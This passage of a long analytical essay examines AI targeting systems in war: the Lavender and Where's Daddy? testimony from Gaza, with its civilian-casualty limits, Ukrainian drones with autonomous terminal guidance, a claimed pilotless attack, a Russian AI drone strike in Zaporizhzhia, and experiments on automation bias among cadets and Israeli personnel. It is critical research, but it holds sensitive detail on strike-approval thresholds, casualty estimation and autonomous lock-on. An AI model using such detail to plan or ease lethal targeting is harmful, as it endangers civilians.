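The target file for a home listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill, and a general directive determined which files staff could act on. Under "Collateral Damage 5", for example, they could attack any target if they expected to kill five civilians or fewer. Raising the limit to 15 would immediately allow attacks on many more houses, even if staff had learned nothing new about the people in them.

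Two of the Lavender sources said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. It approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander on several occasions. B. recalled that staff hardly counted the people in a house in the first week. The limit for junior militants then fell from 15 to five, which made attacks difficult when the whole family was at home. It later rose again. A. said nobody weighed a particular junior militant's importance against the people who would die with him. The military says it makes this assessment for every target.

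These limits were high by earlier standards. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State, has said that the limit on civilian deaths for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

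A limit on civilian casualties also protects people only if the estimate is accurate. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby mast and divided the total by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

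If 4,000 people live in a district and 900 phones connect, the estimated share of residents still present is 22.5 per cent, which gives a green light. But if half the people present are children without phones or adults with flat batteries, the true figure is 45 per cent. Even with a correct average, the commander would not know whether a particular building was empty or full. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations.

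### Hurried operators and permissive commanders

Several experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed later in April 2024 thought that the orders mattered more than the 20 seconds staff reportedly spent checking each target, which have been the focus of public discussion of Lavender. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said that people decided how the army used the technology. In 4S's *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, Suchman also drew attention to the looser rules for authorising strikes.

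Suppose an army bombs 1,000 houses, each containing one marked man and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 100 of the marked men were civilians marked by mistake, the attacks would kill 10,100 civilians. A perfect reviewer would stop those 100 attacks and save 1,100 people. A limit of five civilian deaths per attack would rule out all 1,000 attacks, even if nobody checked the names. With a limit of 15, the perfect reviewer would still approve the other 900 attacks, which would kill 9,000 civilians.

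B., one of the officers, described superiors shouting for more targets, and said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army lowered the threshold for attack. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that forces also bombed vehicles leaving the scene of an attack without specific intelligence about who was inside, assuming that a senior Hamas figure might be escaping. Permissive rules could evidently lead to such attacks even without a rating from Lavender.

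But the effect of the rules also depended on the software. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets within weeks. An allowance of 15 civilian deaths per target permits at most 750 deaths if the targets are 50 commanders, but 15,000 if they are 1,000 junior militants. The army could not have found that many junior militants quickly by its old methods. Israeli commanders also did not make all the important choices, as the case of the officer who added 1,200 names shows.

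Based on this testimony, the thresholds probably account for more of the civilian deaths than the operators' haste does. Haste mattered more for the men Lavender marked by mistake, because a proper review was their best chance of being taken off the list.

### A recommendation that becomes the decision

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the reports from Gaza to challenge the assumption that decision-support systems are benign because they only assist people. They argue that these systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions, including those about precautions to protect civilians.

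The Lavender testimony shows how this can happen even when officers can still reject a target. Under the old procedure, an officer had to assemble a case against someone before he became a target. Lavender gave her the target first, and she then needed a reason to reject him. The only check she had to make was whether the target was a man. The sources said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's marking of a person essentially as an order.

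Nadibaidze and colleagues add that the output of one system can become the input of another, as when Where's Daddy? received names from Lavender. An officer alerted that a wanted man has come home has to make a decision about the house, and may think that someone else has already settled whether the man is a militant.

More senior officers could have even less information. According to the Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A former senior official was not sure that the people who prepared the reports knew either. A commander who wanted to be more sceptical of machine predictions could not have told from the reports which findings to question.

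Unit 8200 also cut Arabic specialists, who were among the people best placed to spot mistakes, and hired more engineers. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. The unit's commander during these changes, Yossi Sariel, wrote a book calling human analysts a bottleneck. He resigned in late 2024 over the failure to prevent the 7 October attack, Gizmodo reports.

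Anna Rosalie Greipl, a legal researcher in Geneva, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that software can influence how an officer classifies someone under the law of war even if it makes no legal classification itself. A rating of 90 means that a man resembles known militants in the data. The officer must separately decide whether she may lawfully kill him, but she can easily mistake the rating for an answer.

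B. defended relying on the software because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost someone. His argument is reasonable, because grief is a bad basis for choosing whom to kill. But he also called the early atmosphere vindictive and the rules very lenient, and people in that atmosphere were setting the software's threshold and the number of civilian deaths allowed. Experiments, including one with Israeli personnel, can test more directly whether a machine's recommendation changes how officers judge a target.

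### What would corroborate the testimony

These witnesses described practices they had taken part in, and several admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them. Two news organisations heard similar accounts of the checks for male targets, though some of the Post's anonymous sources could be the same people who spoke to +972. The testimony is good evidence that some units worked this way, but it cannot show how many did or for how long. People who agree to talk to reporters may be unusually troubled by what they did, and an officer may prefer to blame the software or his superiors.

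The witnesses' accounts differ on how long these practices lasted. E. said the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants after only a week or two, to save bombs. Yet the general approval to use Lavender reportedly came roughly two weeks into the war, and another source said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of names some weeks later. A. recalled that the high civilian limits applied for most of his service. If E. is right, far fewer people may have died after a 20-second check than the length of the list suggests.

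The Israeli military probably has records that could settle much of this. If the software logged when an officer opened and approved each file, the log would show how common 20-second reviews were. The results of the original sample would show what the checkers counted as an error. Researchers would also need the rating threshold and civilian limit in force each day, matched to the strikes and the identities of the dead. They could then see whether deaths rose when officers spent less time on each name, or when commanders changed the limits.

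## Accounts from drone operators in Ukraine

A Ukrainian drone pilot can usually see what he is about to hit, unlike the officer in Gaza who approved targets after hearing a man's voice. But Russian jamming often cuts his link to the drone before it reaches the target, so some pilots now use automatic terminal guidance, in which software flies the last part of the route. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the image, and the drone keeps flying towards it after he loses the video and control of the drone.

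In 2025 a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, used a Bumblebee drone to attack abandoned warehouses in Borysivka, a village near the Russian border. C. J. Chivers described the attack in the New York Times Magazine, and VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* retells it in Vietnamese. Reconnaissance drone video had shown signs that a Russian drone crew was moving in. Two other pilots attacked first with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both down. Lipa then flew the Bumblebee, which can finish an attack by itself. Bober compared its video with a digital map and confirmed the building. Lipa said "Locked" and flipped a switch to give the software control.

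The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down, hit an outside wall and exploded, according to the copy of Chivers's report in the AI Incident Database. Another drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether any soldiers had been hurt.

Lipa and Bober chose the building, and the software only steered the drone towards it. But they decided to attack based on the earlier reconnaissance. The Bumblebee's camera was pointing at a wall, so they could not have known from its video whether the Russians were still inside.

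### What the pilot can still change

Designs differ, but a typical attack leaves the pilot with less to see and do at each stage.

| Stage | What the pilot sees | What he can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Live video, sometimes with boxes around possible targets | He can look elsewhere or give up the attack |
| Locking on | The object he is about to mark, perhaps small or blurred | He can mark something else, or nothing |
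| Software steering, link working | Live video | He may be able to take back control, if the design allows it |
| Software steering, link lost | Nothing from this drone | Nothing |
| After impact | Nothing, unless another drone is filming | He can only decide whether to attack again |

Software may influence a drone pilot's search for targets. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) describes strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps in which the pilot's screen shows green boxes around potential targets.

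Jamming can interfere with the pilot's decision to lock on before it affects the steering. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the manufacturer PG Robotics, explains in 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* that the link has to last until the drone is close enough for the software to take over. If the pilot isn't confident in the picture by then, the approach is at risk. He needs a better link just to see a target when the jamming around it is heavier. A pilot who expects to lose the picture has a reason to lock on early, when he can see less.

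Better software lets the pilot do this from further away. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the range of target recognition at 300 metres in earlier systems, about one kilometre on average in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. The longer range helps the pilot overcome jamming, but it also adds up to a minute in which a passer-by could reach the target and nobody could call the drone off.

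In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot called Mex from Ukraine's 58th brigade said he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the software's extra guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". The software had been trained on vehicles such as cars and motorcycles, and if he set a mark while the drone was still two or three kilometres from a car, it adjusted to the car. This helps if he meant to hit that car, but if two cars are close together, the software may be choosing between them.

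Systems also differ in how the software takes over. Lipa flipped a switch while he still had a picture. Kyiv Post reports that TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, advertises a module that takes control when communication is lost and strikes "Alone. Without you". With that module, the software starts steering when the pilot can no longer stop it.

### How often it works

These accounts mostly come from reporters who met a crew or interviewed a commander, and from people who make the equipment. None involved months of observation like the fieldwork with American crews. Ukrainian units also publish videos of their successful strikes, and have little reason to publish footage of pilots failing to lock on.

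Developers have claimed that their drones hit 80 per cent of targets. According to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* article, "Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, said his unit had tried the technology "a couple of times", with inconclusive results. It could lock on only to targets that stood out clearly from their background. He added that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could also reach 80 per cent.

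A hit rate means little unless we know which attempts it includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and jamming or poor pictures prevent 60 of them from locking onto a target. If 32 of the other 40 hit their targets, the developer can report a hit rate of 80 per cent, even though only 32 of the 100 drones launched hit a target.

The CSIS report says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A gain that large is impossible for Michael's skilled pilot, who already hits 80 per cent of the time, so it must come from crews who now miss at least two times in three. Breaking Defense (2025) gives a plausible reason for such misses: the operator may be tired, badly trained or shaking with fear. Yaroslav Azhnyuk claimed far more in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), where he said that artificial intelligence "can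 make you 10,000 times more effective". He was speaking loosely, and he has a commercial interest, since his company makes an autonomous drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use.

Camouflage and movement cause much of the trouble. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes these systems as able to follow a moving target, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says they could not do so reliably. The Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin makes a similar point to Michael's about camouflage. He said in Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (2026) that software can recognise a vehicle, but an experienced pilot can work out from indirect signs where one is hidden. Life.ru receives state funding, and Kuzyakin has his own designs to defend, but he had no reason to support a Ukrainian commander's account.

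The CSIS report, by contrast, says that software can identify decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both may be true at different times. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Russian forces have painted trucks with bold stripes to confuse recognition software. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, said that a person would easily spot the disguise, but the software would need retraining on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. By then the Russians could have changed the pattern.

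Retraining is also risky. Geert De Cubber, of Belgium's military academy, warned that software learning to recognise military buses could learn too broad a pattern and pick out school buses as well. Ukraine has been attacking trucks on roads that civilians use, so a similar mistake could easily happen there.

### When crews refuse it

In 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukho, of a drone regiment in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, says that his soldiers use systems that lock on, track a target and fly the last few metres, but not drones that select and attack targets by themselves. In the part of Chivers's report reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, a captain in Lipa's brigade is unimpressed by talk of killer robots and calls the technology interesting but only "a first step".

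Officers who talk to the press know that Ukraine's stated policy requires a human decision, so their assurances about targets are weaker evidence than their complaints about equipment. A commander gains little by telling a reporter that a Ukrainian product disappointed him, though pride in his pilots' skill may influence what he says. Lipa's brigade is among the most sophisticated in the National Guard, and ordinary units may use the same software with less care.

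At first, most pilots had no such choice. Breaking Defense reports that of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* says the government planned to include AI guidance in about half of the drones it bought in 2025. Pavlov and Hunder reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of such systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, and was making several million drones a year. They give no total for drones with AI guidance, but the government had probably fallen short of its plan.

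The same Euromaidan Press article advertises AI drones that need only 30 minutes' training. That may be enough time to learn how to mark a target, but it isn't enough to learn to recognise a farm truck from a kilometre away on a bad screen. Pilots used to pick up that skill during the months it took them to learn to fly well.

### Losses, shortages and the plan to move pilots away

Both armies hunt drone pilots, and Lipa's target was a drone crew. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, has attacked Ukrainian crews well behind the front since 2024. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Wounded soldiers may wait one to three days for evacuation. Such heavy losses were surely exceptional, but a pilot who has lost even a few colleagues this way will want to launch quickly and leave.

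Replacements are scarce. According to the same article, Mykhailo Fedorov said on becoming defence minister that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. Many front-line units had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Fedorov, who has since lost the post, said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He first wanted operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and the eventual aim was full autonomy.

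The near-term goal of moving pilots away from the front could improve decisions, because a pilot in a safe city is less tired and frightened and can ask a colleague to look at the screen. The eventual aim would take the choice of target away from the pilot altogether. Jamming makes that step tempting, because a pilot far from the front still needs a working link to the drone when it is over the target. Fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable, avoid the jamming and let the pilot steer until impact, but only as far as the cable reaches.

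Ukraine also has too few people to look at everything it collects. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that searches video for targets, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. That is more than one a minute, day and night, though many units share the work. Pilots may soon have to divide their attention among several drones as well. RFE/RL reports that the US-made Hornet has a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which an operator picks an object that the software may have flagged and the drone then attacks it. One person could supervise several Hornets, a job much like that of the American targeter who kept clicking "accept".

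The case for autonomy is strongest for interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones, because their targets are fast and usually carry nobody. But accounts conflict on whether a human must approve each attack. The Cipher Brief says that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor does not need this approval. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that the operator of its new interceptors selects the target and gives the order to engage. The two accounts may describe different models, or one may describe what the drones can do and the other what policy requires.

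Sales claims about interceptor drones are also a problem. Lange (2026), a critic of the industry who was promoting his own series of articles, says that most interceptor demonstrations bring down few or no target drones, and that buyers rely on polished videos. He also notes that Ukraine still employs thousands of interceptor pilots. This is a better argument than his general warning about hype, because a country so short of soldiers would be unlikely to keep them in jobs that software could do.

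### A claimed test without pilots

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said in 2026 that a fully autonomous attack had taken place about two years earlier. According to 24 Канал, ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and searched for targets in a "Terminator" mode. The people who launched them had no link to the drones and no video. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later visited the area and found what he described as a couple of dead soldiers and a truck.

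Ars Technica's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports a drone manufacturer's account of the attack, which he gave in an interview at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London. He has an obvious interest in claiming the first such attack. Nobody has published video of it, and something else could have hit the soldiers and trucks in that area. If he is telling the truth, the operators decided only where and when to launch, and could not have known whether the drones would find soldiers, farmers or nobody.

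24 Канал explains that Ukraine did not repeat the test because its rules effectively forbid software from making the final decision to strike. A spokesman for Brave1, the government-backed defence technology programme, also told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. Yet according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Fedorov said in the summer of 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Officials may not count tests as an exception to the rule.

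### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team believe that people programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that on arrival it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

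| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Ukrainian investigators and officials | Nobody was steering by radio |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition | New York Times reporters photographed modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model | The drones could process what their cameras saw |
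| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drone could navigate by landmarks |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack, including propane tanks | Ukrainian officials and experts | The drone could choose a target of that kind |

Only the code is direct evidence about the choice of target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas might be following a programmed route, and the computer and the terrain pictures could be used for that too. Officials say they could read the code because the module was not encrypted, but the public has only their description of the code.

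The drones that reporters saw were not the one that killed people. Rzeczpospolita writes that the two drones shown to reporters had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Kramer says that the forensic team examined wreckage from the fatal strike, but Meduza notes that this wreckage does not appear in his article. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore depends on Ukrainian investigators having matched it correctly to the others. They probably did, but Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia crossed this line first, and Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting.

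Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and that claim is well supported. She was more cautious about the deaths, which would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind if the findings are confirmed. An independent laboratory could resolve much of the remaining doubt by examining the module from the fatal drone and running its code on pictures of the petrol station.

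Even if the investigators are right, people made the worst decision. Someone in the Russian forces sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and someone trained its software to look for propane tanks, which the station was likely to have. The software chose among objects that people had already decided to attack. The drone apparently failed to reach the one the software chose, so the deaths may have resulted from bad steering as much as from bad target selection.

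The people who programmed this drone could not see Bubynets running and had no way to stop it. A pilot with a working video link might have seen her and turned the drone away, although a pilot under orders to blow up a petrol station might well have carried on.

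## Experiments and surveys with soldiers and officers

In an experiment, researchers can show hundreds of people the same invented target and change only the advice that comes with it. They can't rerun a real strike this way, for example by repeating the attack on the petrol station with a pilot watching the video. They also know the right answer in an experiment, which investigators of real strikes often never learn. This lets them test directly whether an operator would refuse a wrong recommendation. If she would, she is making the decision, at least in part, when she approves a recommendation.

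### Earlier experiments

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, worked on displays for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The operator has to choose which missile in the air to send to a new target, and software can narrow the choice or recommend a missile. In a 2004 paper, Cummings argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to accept it and stop looking for information that contradicts it, especially when short of time. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites her for the point that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight more formal than meaningful.

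Colin Holbrook and his colleagues published two drone-strike simulations in 2024. Their volunteers, who were not soldiers, briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, but people reversed their decisions in most of those cases and did considerably worse as a result.

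These volunteers could not look at the mark again. Someone who only half remembers a picture has a fair reason to accept a second opinion if she assumes that the adviser saw it better. The simulations are therefore good evidence about operators who cannot check an output, such as a commander looking at a fused symbol on a map, but weaker evidence about an analyst who still has the video.

In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. In China and Russia, they surveyed only people in cities. People changed their answers more often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested.

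They also found that automation bias varied with knowledge of artificial intelligence in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People with a little background relied on the algorithm too much, and those with more background relied on it less. However, very few people were at the knowledgeable end. Kahn and colleagues report in their later study of West Point cadets that only 25 of the 9,000 people in the earlier survey answered both of its factual questions about artificial intelligence correctly.

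### Friendly or hostile aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

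Participants learned to tell friendly from hostile aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied three things at random:

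- whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested
- whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer. The main results come from the five easier aircraft, because participants could check the advice on those by comparing the picture with the guide. On the harder aircraft, at least one of the three features was completely hidden.

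The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. The study's text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent, so the ratio is more reliable than the figures themselves. Neither group responded very differently to an algorithm than to a human analyst, so deference to advice seems to have had little to do with the adviser being a machine. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of cases after an algorithm's advice and 6.1 per cent after a person's, while the public switched in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent.

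### The same mistakes with different denominators

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Their regression, which adjusts for differences between the two groups, gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for the same mistakes.

The lower figures are the number of mistakes divided by all easy trials in which an algorithm gave advice, including those in which the advice was right. People can make this mistake only when the advice is wrong, so including the other trials, about half the total, lowers the figures. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice. The first row of the table below comes from the study, and the other two are estimates. The second assumes that half the advice was wrong. The third also assumes that people's first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice,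 when cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent.

| Trials counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Public who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with an algorithm's advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only those with wrong advice | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Only those in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

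A commander would want to know how often someone who has the right answer gives it up because the software disagrees. The last row comes closest to measuring this, and it also shows the widest gap. The estimates are rough because the timed trials were harder than the practice, but they suggest that the published percentages understate how much better the cadets did.

The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The regression accounts for several trials coming from the same person, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public) do not overlap.

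### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The study's other main finding, that both groups were averse to algorithms, probably comes from the way Kahn and colleagues counted. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that West Point's training does not appear to reduce this reluctance.

In this study, following advice means switching to it. Suppose a cadet correctly calls an aircraft hostile, the algorithm agrees, and she keeps her answer. She has not rejected the advice, but she has not switched either. If her trial is included in the count, it counts as algorithm aversion.

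The number of trials suggests that the count includes cases in which the algorithm agreed with the first answer. The 702 members of the public each had five easy trials, 3,510 in all, and an algorithm gave advice in about 45 per cent of them, or roughly 1,580. The study counts 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 520, and the study counts 516. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer. But advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, however accurate those answers are, so a count limited to contradictions would have been about half as large.

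The cadets completed 516 trials, and 229 cases were recorded as aversion. If the advice was correct in half the trials, this would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe because they were mostly right to begin with. At their practice accuracy, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 59 times. At least 170 of the 229 cases would then be cadets who agreed with the algorithm and kept a correct answer.

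On the same assumptions, the cadets switched in about 29 of those 59 cases, or half, while the public switched in about 78 of 382, or a fifth. This would mean that the cadets were much better at accepting good advice, which the researchers had predicted but thought they had failed to find. But the estimate is fragile, because the cadets' share would be about two-thirds or one-third if ten more or ten fewer of their trials had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues could settle this by recounting only the trials in which the algorithm and the participant disagreed. Until they do, the study shows that cadets are less prone to automation bias but provides very little evidence about aversion.

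### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with artificial intelligence may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with machines, and the cadets scored much higher than the public on knowledge of the subject. They were also more doubtful that artificial intelligence is more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed with that claim, while the public clearly leaned toward agreeing.

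But the regression counts against part of this explanation. It controlled for whether participants were cadets or members of the public, and neither their background in artificial intelligence nor their beliefs about it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. If knowledge of the technology protected the cadets, people who knew more should also have made fewer of these mistakes within each group.

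The public's practice scores suggest another explanation. With no time limit and an unobstructed view of the aircraft, the public scored 52 per cent, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. Many of them may not have understood the task or may not have been trying, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of effort.

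The groups also differed in other ways. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, while the cadets answered in 2025. Women made up 57 per cent of the public and 28 per cent of the cadets. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help separate the effects of selection from those of training.

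The cadets responded to what they read about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets' response was sensible given the information, but the information was misleading, because the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. An officer who adjusts her trust to a contractor's claims about testing has the same problem if the claims are wrong, so this habit protects her only if someone independent has done the testing.

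### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July, comes closer to studying strike approval than experiments in which people decide which side an aircraft belongs to. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worked on it with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, a political scientist at Haifa. They built a replica of a decision-support system in real use for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

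The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a simulated decision in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the machine because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of worries about the machine's limits and who would be accountable for a mistake.

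Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when they expected a lot of harm to civilians. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the difference.

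The result seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer recommends. The sample is large, its members have military experience, and the task resembles the real one. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption without testing it, so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

But people can trust a machine less than a human and still trust it too much. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 60 are justified. If they approve 85 when the information comes from human analysts and 75 when it comes from software, they are more sceptical of the software, but they have still approved at least 15 unjustified strikes based on its information. To rule out automation bias, researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the officers catch, as the West Point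 study did with aircraft.

Calling the preference "aversion" is similarly problematic because it implies that participants distrusted the software more than it deserved. Their caution may have been reasonable if they had no good evidence that the software was as accurate as a human analyst. Being more cautious when more civilians might die seems particularly reasonable.

Alternatively, the participants may have believed their colleagues too readily, as the air warfare adviser on the Vincennes did. If a human officer and the software provided equally good information, the participants had no better basis for the additional strikes they approved on the officer's word than for those they refused when the information came from the software.

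The testimony about Lavender in Gaza seems to contradict the experiment, since it describes officers who added nothing to the machine's output. Both could be true, because the experiment measured what individuals were inclined to do, while the officers in Gaza described what their army asked them to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly write that an order to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants would be a decision by senior commanders, not an operator's bias. Israeli officers left to themselves may well have been more sceptical than the procedure required.

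### What an explanation changes

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further in his essay, writing that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the software and the human officers. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the explanation in the second experiment consisted of three points of source data, shown with the strike proposal. A blog comment is a weak source, but a targeting officer could plausibly be shown this kind of information.

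The gap may have closed because participants approved more of the software's strikes, or because the added detail made them more critical of the human officers' strikes. Approving more of the software's strikes would be an improvement only if the additional strikes were justified.

In an invented case, software recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved |
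|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations that help officers tell them apart | 78 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations that make every target look convincing | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 94 |

Both kinds of explanation raise the approval rate, so an experiment that measured only approvals would show less aversion in both cases. In the last row, officers approve six more wrong targets than they would without an explanation.

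Software could give a convincing explanation for a wrong target. For the school in Minab, it could have accurately cited the database record, and an officer might have felt better informed without being any closer to finding the mistake.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias that found the best designs encourage people to examine an output critically and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about artificial intelligence. A link to a date-stamped satellite picture would probably help an officer more than a paragraph of reasons, because she could find something in the picture that the software had missed. *Black Box Warfare* gives good reason to test such features with soldiers, but the tests need to include wrong recommendations from the software.

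### Supporting a system without trusting it

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College and the US Naval War College about their views on automated weapons (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, 2023). Most of the officers there were in the middle or upper ranks, and many had been in combat or made decisions about drones.

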